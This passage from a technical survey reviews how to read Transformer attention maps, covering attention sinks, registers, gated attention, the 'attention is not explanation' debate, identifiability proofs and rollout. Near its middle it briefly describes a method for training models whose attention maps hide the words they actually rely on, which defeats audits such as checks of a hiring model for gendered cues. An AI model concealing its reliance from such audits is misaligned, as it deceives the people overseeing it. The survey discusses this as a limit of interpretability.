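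Special tokens such as [CLS] and the separator [SEP] are not words in the sentence, so many attention maps leave them out. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on [SEP] and 0.04 on "key". Deleting [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises "key" to 0.40, so a head that hardly attended to any word appears to focus on one. It is safer to leave the remaining weights unchanged and print the deleted weight next to the map.

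For an image, one drops the [CLS] column and arranges the patch weights in a grid, as with Grad-CAM. Smaller patches and larger images give finer maps. Some well-known attention maps with crisp outlines come from 480 × 480-pixel images cut into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives a 60 × 60 grid.

### What averaging over heads hides

A common shortcut is to average all heads in a layer, but this can hide a single head's pattern. Suppose one of twelve heads puts 0.9 on the subject, "key", while each of the others puts 0.9 on [SEP] and 0.01 on "key". The average weight on "key" is then 0.08, so the averaged map doesn't show that one head attends strongly to the subject.

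Taking the maximum over heads would keep the 0.9, but also every strong weight from heads that hardly affect the output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) object to both shortcuts in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* because these shortcuts ignore how much heads differ in importance and obscure what individual heads do.

### What heads do in text

Clark and colleagues examined all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Some heads attend mostly by position. Four put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five do the same for the next token. Other heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, and their output is close to an average of the whole passage.

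They also tested whether a head's attention matches grammatical relations between words. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner, and compared the predictions with a corpus annotated for grammar. The baseline always predicts the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

| Relation | Accuracy of the best head | Accuracy of the baseline |
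|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best of 144 heads can beat a baseline slightly by luck, so the small margin for noun modifiers is weak evidence. The margins for direct objects and determiners are far too large to be luck. No single head does well on grammar as a whole, and the best head for subjects, the relation that matters in "the key to the cabinets", is wrong in two cases out of five. But when Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all heads together with embeddings of the two words, it found the right partner for 77% of words. BERT's attention maps therefore contain a good deal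 of grammar, spread over many heads.

Voita and colleagues studied heads in translation models from English to Russian, German and French. Each model's encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads. They used relevance propagation to rank the heads by their contribution to the output, and then looked at what the important ones did:

- **Positional heads** gave their largest weight to a neighbouring token, on the same side, at least 90% of the time.
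- **Syntactic heads** linked words such as verbs and their objects clearly more often than a guess based on distance.
- **Rare-word heads** pointed to the least frequent words in the sentence. Each model had one in its first layer. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

These roles depend partly on the training data. In the Russian models, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time after training on subtitles, but only 45% after training on a standard translation dataset. Voita and colleagues suspect that the subtitles, which contain many more sentences about "I" and "you", make the subject more important for choosing the Russian verb form.

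To find out whether the other heads mattered, they multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. The full models scored about 30 BLEU, a measure of translation quality. On the standard dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15. On subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 of the full model. The heads with recognizable roles were removed last.

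This is good evidence that a few heads can account for most of the model's performance, but it doesn't show that the other heads contributed nothing in the original model. The encoder kept training as heads were removed, and some positional heads took over grammatical functions.

Both studies examined models that are small by current standards, but the studies of agreement in Gemma and Pythia suggest that individual heads also have specific functions in newer models.

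### What heads do in images

The best-known attention maps of images come from DINO, a method for training a ViT without labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained one network to match the output of another on different crops of the same picture. The second network's parameters were a running average of the first one's. Although training provided no object classes or locations, the [CLS] rows of the last layer's attention matrices often traced the objects' outlines, and different heads highlighted different objects or parts.

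To measure this, they kept the largest attention weights that together made up 60% of the total and used the corresponding patches as a mask. They then divided the area where the mask and the true object overlap by the total area the two cover. The best head of a small DINO model scored 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same architecture trained with labels and 22.0% for a random baseline.

Self-supervised training in general seems to have this effect. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and found that three other self-supervised methods, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, could match DINO. The late layers of label-trained models and of CLIP did much worse, although their early and middle layers were closer. *ViTAMINS* (2026) also reports that last-layer maps separate foreground from background across several self-supervised methods, though it bases this on inspecting example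 pictures.

Even in these models, not every head in the last layer outlines objects. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) compared heads on 4,000 photographs by how similar the patches' query, key and value vectors were to one another, and grouped them accordingly. The group that outlined objects included only eight of the twelve heads in the last layer, but also many heads in layers 8 to 10.

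The selected heads were then used to draw boxes around objects with DINOv3, a recent successor of DINO. The share of correct boxes on a standard dataset rose from 26.0% with all last-layer heads to 27.5% with the selected heads, and to 30.8% with selected heads from all layers. The baseline used only keys, so the choice of heads may not account for the whole gain. But the further rise when other layers were added suggests that looking only at the last layer misses a lot.

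All these figures, like Grad-CAM's localization scores, measure overlap with an object rather than faithfulness. A self-supervised model has no class prediction to explain.

### Attention sinks in text

A token can receive a large weight although it contributes little content. Such a token is an attention sink, and mistaking it for an important one is the most common error in reading a map. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and describes them in text models, vision Transformers and models that combine the two. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

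Column totals make sinks easy to find. Each of the n rows in a map sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1, and a sink's total is many times larger. Su and colleagues mention a threshold of 1,000 times the average. No column total can exceed n, so a column in a single map can reach that threshold only if the sequence has more than 1,000 tokens, and shorter inputs need a lower threshold.

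In BERT, the attention sink is usually [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found that it receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage in which [SEP] occurs twice, [SEP] would get 1/64.

"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs has nothing to link when the current word is an adverb, but softmax still forces its attention weights to sum to 1. In that head, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP].

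Heads processing [SEP] put more than 90% of their weight on [SEP] tokens. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because [SEP] would then have to attend to the whole passage. Clark and colleagues also measured how much BERT's training loss would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for [SEP] were very small, which fits the idea that these weights have little effect, although gradients only describe the effect of small changes to the weights.

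Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so spare weight has to go to some token, but this doesn't explain why a particular token gets it. In a model that generates text, the first token is a natural candidate because it is the only one that every position can attend to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studies how the sink arises in GPT-2-style models and concludes that no single mechanism seems to produce every sink. It also notes that some architectures have almost no sink.

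### Correcting weights with the value vectors

If a head uses [SEP] to do nothing, then [SEP] should add almost nothing to the output despite its large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by measuring the length of what each token adds. Let x_j be the vector of token j as it enters the head. The head turns it into a value vector and then multiplies it by its part of the layer's output matrix:

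$$f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\,W^O, \qquad \text{contribution}_{ij} = \lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

The corrected map is the attention map with each column multiplied by the length of the corresponding token's transformed value vector. In the three-token example, the values are plain numbers and there is no output matrix, so each length is the absolute value of the number.

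| | Attention weight | Weighted length | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.665 | 0.067 | 10% |
| Token 2 | 0.245 | 0.489 | 76% |
| Token 3 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 14% |

Token 1 drops from first place to last, and Token 2 now dominates, as it does in the actual output. But the correction loses the sign, so the map doesn't show that Token 3 lowers the output. The lengths add up to 0.646, while the output is only 0.466, because contributions in opposite directions partly cancel. Contributions from different heads can also cancel, and adding their vectors before measuring the length accounts for this.

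In BERT, [SEP] contributes little because its transformed value vectors are short. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these vectors tend to be shorter when [SEP] receives more attention (a rank correlation of −0.69), while for ordinary words there was almost no relation (−0.06). BERT also produces shorter vectors for frequent words than for rare ones, but gives both about the same attention weights, so a word like "the" contributes less than the raw map suggests.

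The corrected weights also did better in a German-to-English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight and compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with corrected ones, mainly because a marker at the end of the sentence often received large raw weights but had a short vector.

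The correction takes little compute and is exact for a single head's output, so there is little reason to show raw weights when the value vectors are available. Like the raw map, it does not account for later layers.

### Bright patches in the background

Vision Transformers have a similar problem, but the patches involved do carry information. Attention maps of many large models show a few very bright spots in empty sky or on a plain wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such spots in a model trained on labels, in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and in DINOv2, the successor of DINO. Among the models they examined, only the original DINO had clean maps.

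The bright spots belong to tokens whose vectors have about ten times the norm of the others. These tokens made up 2.37% of all tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They first stood out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of the training. They occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tend to appear at patches that look much like their neighbours.

To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token, but only 22.8% of the time from a bright-spot token. When the task was to identify the type of aircraft in the image, accuracy was 17.1% from an ordinary token and 79.1% from a bright-spot token. They conclude that large models learn to discard redundant patches and use the freed tokens to store information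 about the whole image.

A bright spot in the sky may therefore show that [CLS] is receiving information about the aeroplane from a token that originally represented sky. Correcting for the length of value vectors may not remove the spot, because the token could be making a real contribution, but drawing that contribution over the sky is misleading.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long vectors in an OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 6. They could move the bright spots to any patches, even into the shape of a heart, by changing where these neurons were active. The [CLS] token's attention moved to the same patches. A patch can therefore be bright in the attention map for reasons unrelated to its image content.

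Plotting the lengths of a ViT's output tokens is a useful check before reading its attention map. A separate cluster of very long tokens is a warning sign. The cutoff for "very long" depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2% of each model's tokens as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but it can't show whether a model has a separate cluster, because every model has a longest 2%.

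### Registers and gates

Darcet and colleagues give the model other places to store information by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training. They discard these tokens at the output. One register was enough to remove the bright spots, but they used four in their main experiments.

Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same, but a method that finds objects from the model's features improved greatly in two of three models. On one dataset, its share of correct boxes rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with the label-trained model. With OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, even though the long vectors were gone, so removing the artefacts doesn't guarantee better object outlines.

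Retraining a large model just to get a readable map is rarely an option, so Jiang and colleagues add a register to an already trained model. They append a token of zeros, copy to it the highest activation of each neuron responsible for the bright spots, and set those neurons to zero everywhere else. The bright spots disappear from the image, and the maps look much like those of a model trained with registers. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%.

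Deleting the activations that spoil the map would harm the model, which needs them somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without providing a register, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%.

For language models, a change to the architecture can remove the need for a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

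$$O' = O \odot \sigma(XW_g)$$

Here X holds the token vectors entering the layer, W_g is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When a head's output isn't needed, its gate can now close, so the head doesn't have to send its attention to the first token. The first token's share of attention, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better.

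Gates make the attention map look cleaner, but the map doesn't show the gate values. If a head gives "key" an attention weight of 0.8 while its gate is almost closed, the head contributes almost nothing. In a gated model, one should therefore apply the gate to the value vectors before measuring their length.

### Filtering out weak weights

Another way to get a cleaner map is to leave the model alone and discard weak attention weights afterwards. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, first multiply each head's maps across layers, a step borrowed from attention rollout, but without averaging the heads. For each head, they then calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting values, and keep only those that reach

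$$\mu + K\sigma$$

Values that pass the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. The final heatmap is a sum over heads, each weighted by its largest value before filtering. Results were best with K between 0.5 and 1. Lower thresholds let in noise, and higher ones removed useful regions.

Filtering made the maps more plausible, but its effect on faithfulness was less clear. On everyday scenes with several objects, the filtered maps overlapped more with where people pointed when viewing the image (0.704 against 0.647 for plain rollout, on a scale from 0 to 1). In a masking test on the same images, the two methods scored almost the same (0.323 and 0.324, where lower is better). On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filtered maps did somewhat better in the masking test (0.323 against 0.345), though scores varied widely between images. Filtering added little computing time, with filtered maps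 taking 12 milliseconds per image and plain rollout taking 11.

The method matches heads across layers by number, multiplying head 3 of one layer with head 3 of the next, for example, although the numbering is arbitrary. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, would change the heatmap but leave the model's predictions exactly the same.

The filter relies on rare, strong weights marking important regions, but bright background patches also have rare, strong weights. As a simplified example, suppose that in a single row over 196 patches, one patch of sky receives 0.5, each of 20 patches on the object receives 0.02, and the remaining 175 patches share 0.1. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation 0.036, so the threshold with K = 1 is 0.041, and only the sky passes. Lowering K to 0.5 reduces the threshold to 0.023, which still removes the whole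 object. A model with such patches would need registers added before filtering, because otherwise the filter will keep these background artefacts.

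## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

An attention map shows only how a head mixed its inputs, even when the map has no sinks or background artefacts. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether such a map explains the model's prediction. Most of the experiments used recurrent text classifiers rather than Transformers. These classifiers are a favourable case for attention as an explanation because they have a single attention map followed by only a small classifier, so there is no need to choose among heads or account for later layers.

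### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assume that attention weights should meet two conditions if they explain a prediction faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction. Otherwise, the new weights would explain the original prediction equally well.

They tested both premises on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier receives the weighted average. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions about a passage, and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For comparison, they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes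 each word separately.

They measured each word's importance in two ways, by the size of the input gradient with the attention weights held fixed and by the leave-one-out score. They then ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by each importance measure, and computed Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. Without ties, τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

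| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Hockey or baseball posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With the simple encoder, they agree on about 82%.

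Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But this noise would also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on every task except inference, those two agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

For the premise about different weights, they first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times while leaving the hidden states alone. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste", yet shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Next, they searched for weights α′ as far as possible from the original α that barely change the output ŷ:

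$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for weights that don't overlap. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, and ε was 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

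Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these records indicate the diagnosis almost with certainty, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

The LSTM is probably the reason for much of this. Suppose it has spread the evidence from "waste" over the whole review, so that every hidden state alone would give a score between 1.9 and 2.1 for "negative". Any weighted average of the states would then give a score in the same range. The simple encoder can't spread evidence this way, which is consistent with its much higher agreement.

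### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with its other parameters. The search for alternatives ignored those parameters and treated each text separately, so it never produced a model that would assign the alternative weights. They find it unsurprising that many sets of weights give about the same prediction, since an average IMDB review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number.

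They propose four tests, which they ran on the classification tasks:

- **Equal weights.** They trained the model with attention fixed at the same weight for every word. On IMDB, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.879, compared with 0.902 with learned attention. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on two news datasets by less than 0.01. They dropped those two, since attention the model doesn't need can't explain much.
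- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models from different starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it already varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less impressive.
- **A guided simple model.** They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a model that processes each word separately, and measured how well it classified with them.
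- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second LSTM to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible.

The adversary test partly supports Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, and its outputs differed from the original model's by 0.014 on average. The mean JSD between their attention weights was 0.405. So a complete model can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, although the difference in attention is smaller than when one searches for alternative weights separately for each text.

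Wiegreffe and Pinter's main evidence in favour of attention came from the guided model. The table shows the model's F1 scores with weights from different sources. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
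| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It performed much worse with adversarial weights, except on the anemia dataset.

But this test measures whether the highlighted words are informative on their own, not whether the LSTM relied on them. The adversarial LSTM that supplied the IMDB weights had an F1 score of 0.905. It could predict this well while attending to uninformative words because its recurrent part had carried the evidence to those positions. It did use these attention weights, but a heatmap of them would still have misled a reader about which words the prediction depended on.

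### "An" explanation and "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, but not the only one. In the film review example, "the model gave the hidden state at 'waste' the largest weight" accurately describes one step in the computation, even if many other weights would have led to the same answer. "The model called the review negative because of 'waste' and not because of other words" is a much stronger claim, and the alternative weights are evidence against it.

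Readers usually interpret a heatmap in the stronger sense, that the highlighted words rather than others explain the prediction. When an applicant asks why a model rejected their loan application, the highlighted words are of little use if highlighting different ones would have been equally justified.

Alternative weights don't always show that a map is meaningless, though. A review may contain several phrases that would each be enough for a negative prediction. The text then supports more than one explanation, and a map that highlights only one of the phrases is incomplete rather than wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this complication and would want a model to highlight every sufficient phrase. The same argument doesn't justify moving the weight from "waste" to "was", because "was" expresses no opinion.

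### Erasing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They examined only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, and left open how the hidden states relate to the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

Erasing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But when the model attended over sentences, neither erasure changed its decision in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

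They then erased attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the model's decision changed. Ranking by attention weight took fewer erasures than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better. In every model whose encoder mixes information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often reduced the number by a few more.

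These results also depended on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until most of the weights had been removed. It changed after far fewer removals when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

The task also matters. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) ran the same kind of test and found that in question answering, following an ordinary LSTM's attention ranking changed the decision quickly. Answering a question depends on a particular piece of the passage, whereas the evidence for a film review's verdict may be anywhere in the review.

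### Why not use saliency instead?

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that the dispute overlooks a simpler option, saliency methods. Participants in the dispute mostly want to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and the implied user of the explanation is a model developer, who needs a faithful answer more than a plausible one. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and follow the computation from the input embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one point along the way, where the vectors already contain information from other words.

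They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, researchers could use them directly. Extracting attention takes little computation, but computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass.

To estimate a word's contribution rather than the output's sensitivity to it, they describe gradient × input, the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding xᵢ:

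$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_{x_i} S_c \cdot x_i$$

Like integrated gradients, this score can be negative, so it can show that a word counted against class c, which an attention weight can't.

This argument is hard to answer for a developer who wants scores for input words. It shows that saliency methods are designed to measure the right quantity, but not that they measure it accurately. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that no list of word scores can fully explain a deep network. They also defend studying what attention heads do, as Voita and colleagues did. That work examines how the model operates, and attention weights are part of how it operates.

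### What carries over to Transformers

The figures from LSTMs don't transfer directly to Transformers. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention may behave differently. An LSTM moves information between words before attention is applied, so a plain average of its states loses little. In a Transformer, attention is the only route between tokens. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which translation got much worse with equal weights, while random weights hardly affected text classification. Individual Transformer heads may still be dispensable, as Voita and colleagues showed by removing most encoder heads.

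How well attention weights explain a prediction may also depend on the formula used to compute them. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked hidden states by attention weight and measured how much information the states at each rank carry about the output. Additive attention, which is common in LSTMs, tracked this information better than the scaled dot product that Transformers use. However, their classifiers had no queries, so in the classification tasks the dot product became a single learned score per state, which is very different from self-attention.

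The problem of mixed vectors does carry over. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other tokens supply only about a fifth of an attention block's output. Other tokens have a larger share in Brunner and colleagues' estimates because these follow the mixing through all preceding layers and divide the total among 58 tokens on average, so many small contributions add up.

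Even so, the position's own token was the largest single contributor for about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a learned linear map could identify it from the final vector 93% of the time. Labelling a column of the attention map with its word is therefore usually defensible, although much of what that position passes on came from other tokens.

Models can also be trained to have misleading attention weights. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains a model to give certain words little attention while still relying on them. According to Brunner and colleagues, this works on self-attention models with very little loss of accuracy. An auditor checking whether a hiring model uses gendered words therefore can't rule this out from its attention maps.

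### Different weights with the same output

Researchers found alternative attention weights for LSTMs by searching. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives exist for Transformers whenever the input is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely.

Take one row a of an attention map over 512 tokens, BERT's maximum. The head's output for that row is aT, where the rows of T are the transformed value vectors. Changing the weights by δ leaves the output the same if

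$$\delta T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. The transformed vectors are long, but the head computes them from value vectors with only 64 components, so T has rank at most 64. The first condition therefore gives at most 64 independent equations, and the second adds one more. With 512 unknowns, the weights can change in at least 512 − 64 − 1 = 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

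The new weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them nonnegative. The step may have to be tiny if it lowers a weight that is already close to zero, as can happen when a row has nearly all its weight on one token.

By the same count, a ViT with 197 tokens and 64-dimensional values has at least 132 directions. With 64 tokens or fewer, the weights are unique if no value vector is a linear combination of the others.

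The head with three tokens and one-component values has 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 such direction. Following it takes most of the weight away from Token 1:

| | Value | Original weight | Alternative weight | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.465 | 0.186 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 0.090 | 0.470 | −0.093 |
| Output | | 0.466 | 0.466 | 0.466 |

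The heatmaps would look very different, but the rest of the model would receive exactly the same number. Correcting the weights for the length of the value vectors doesn't remove the ambiguity, because token 3's contribution is −0.090 with the original weights and −0.470 with the alternative ones.

The last column shows effective attention, the remedy that Brunner and colleagues propose. It removes the part of each row that T maps to zero, so weights with the same output have the same effective attention. In BERT, it removed the large peak on [SEP] in the middle layers, which agrees with the finding that [SEP] has short value vectors. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) also found that effective attention in BERT ignores [SEP] and punctuation, but not [CLS], and highlights features relevant to the task.

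However, effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. It can also reflect the values more than where the head attended. In the three-token head, it is always a multiple of the column of values, whatever the query.

### How much the proof shows

The proof is correct, but the model computes exactly one set of attention weights for each input, and these can be read directly rather than inferred from a head's output. The proof therefore doesn't rule out attention as "an explanation", but it is evidence against the stronger claim that the output depended on this particular distribution of attention.

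Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that alternative weights should also be ones the head could have computed. A head computes its scores from queries and keys with 64 components, so the matrix of scores before softmax has rank at most 64. They took a set of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternative attention maps for each, and worked out which scores would produce them. Every map required a score matrix with rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

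That rules out randomly constructed alternatives but not all others, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard the weights as prone to being non-unique. They suggest changing the architecture. With value vectors of 512 components, the weights in their model were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens, with no loss of accuracy across ten classification datasets.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, keep the architecture and change the projection so that each row still sums to 1. In the three-token head, both the original and the alternative weights then become 0.328, 0.369 and 0.304. These are all positive, but the method can also produce negative weights. With values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the third weight becomes −0.15. The projected weights are unique and preserve the output, but in the three-token head they hide that the model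 attended mostly to Token 1.

### Tests on language models

Researchers still commonly study Transformers by tracing attention between words. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which they extract every head's attention map, follow the strongest weights and combine them across layers. Researchers who do this assume that attention reflects the flow of meaningful content.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks matter to small language models through the attention they receive. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores before softmax, in every layer and head. At the highest setting, the tokens received 16–24% more attention. If they mattered through that attention, predictions should have improved.

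GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA showed no significant improvement. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse, though only two runs support this. OPT-1.3B improved when the relevant distance was short and got slightly worse when it was long, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens help through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive.

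The experiment is weaker evidence about heatmaps than it may seem. Extra attention can change a prediction without improving it, and changing attention in all heads in the same direction doesn't test whether one head's weights on one input mattered. Also, the increase in attention was confirmed only for tokens five positions away, although many of the null results concern longer distances.

The same paper argues that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. But of its two stronger models, the one whose attention faded less also retrieved better. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in the smaller LLaMA. OPT picked the right name from among four in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA.

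*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on yes/no questions about a passage. When single words were deleted from the passage instead of whole sentences, agreement between models on the effects of deletion fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while agreement between their attention maps barely changed. Two models can therefore attend to mostly the same words and still differ in which words their answers depend on.

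## Combining attention across layers and making it class-specific

The LSTM classifiers in the dispute over attention had a single attention map, but a Transformer has maps in every layer. From the second layer on, the weights apply to vectors in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens. Attention rollout and attention flow trace these weights back to the input tokens. Each method produces the same heatmap for every class, so later methods also use the gradient of the class score.

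### Why the last layer's map can mislead

Consider a Transformer with two tokens, two layers and one head per layer, with these attention maps:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, Token 1 puts 0.2 of its attention on position 1 and 0.8 on position 2. Both positions already hold a mixture of the two tokens, because in layer 1 position 1 drew 90% from itself and position 2 drew half from Token 1. Following the weights through both layers gives Token 1 a share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 and Token 2 a share of 0.42, even before counting the residual connections. The layer 2 weights alone would have made Token 2 look four times as important as Token 1.

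Attention maps from late layers can also be uninformative. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples from their six-layer agreement model, attention from [CLS] is almost uniform across the sentence in every layer above the third. They suggest that the vectors at different positions may all carry similar information by then.

### Attention rollout

Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of content that one token takes from another. If V holds the token vectors, and one ignores the value and output matrices, an attention step with its residual connection computes V + AV = (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of A + I sums to 2, and halving the matrix makes the rows sum to 1 again. Rollout multiplies the halved matrices of all L layers:

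$$\tilde A^{(l)} = 0.5A^{(l)} + 0.5I, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)}\tilde A^{(L-1)}\cdots \tilde A^{(1)}$$

In a layer with several heads, A^(l) is the average of their maps. The product multiplies the weights along each path from a token in the last layer down to an input token, and adds up all the paths. In a classifier, the [CLS] row of R is the heatmap. For the two-token example, the matrices are

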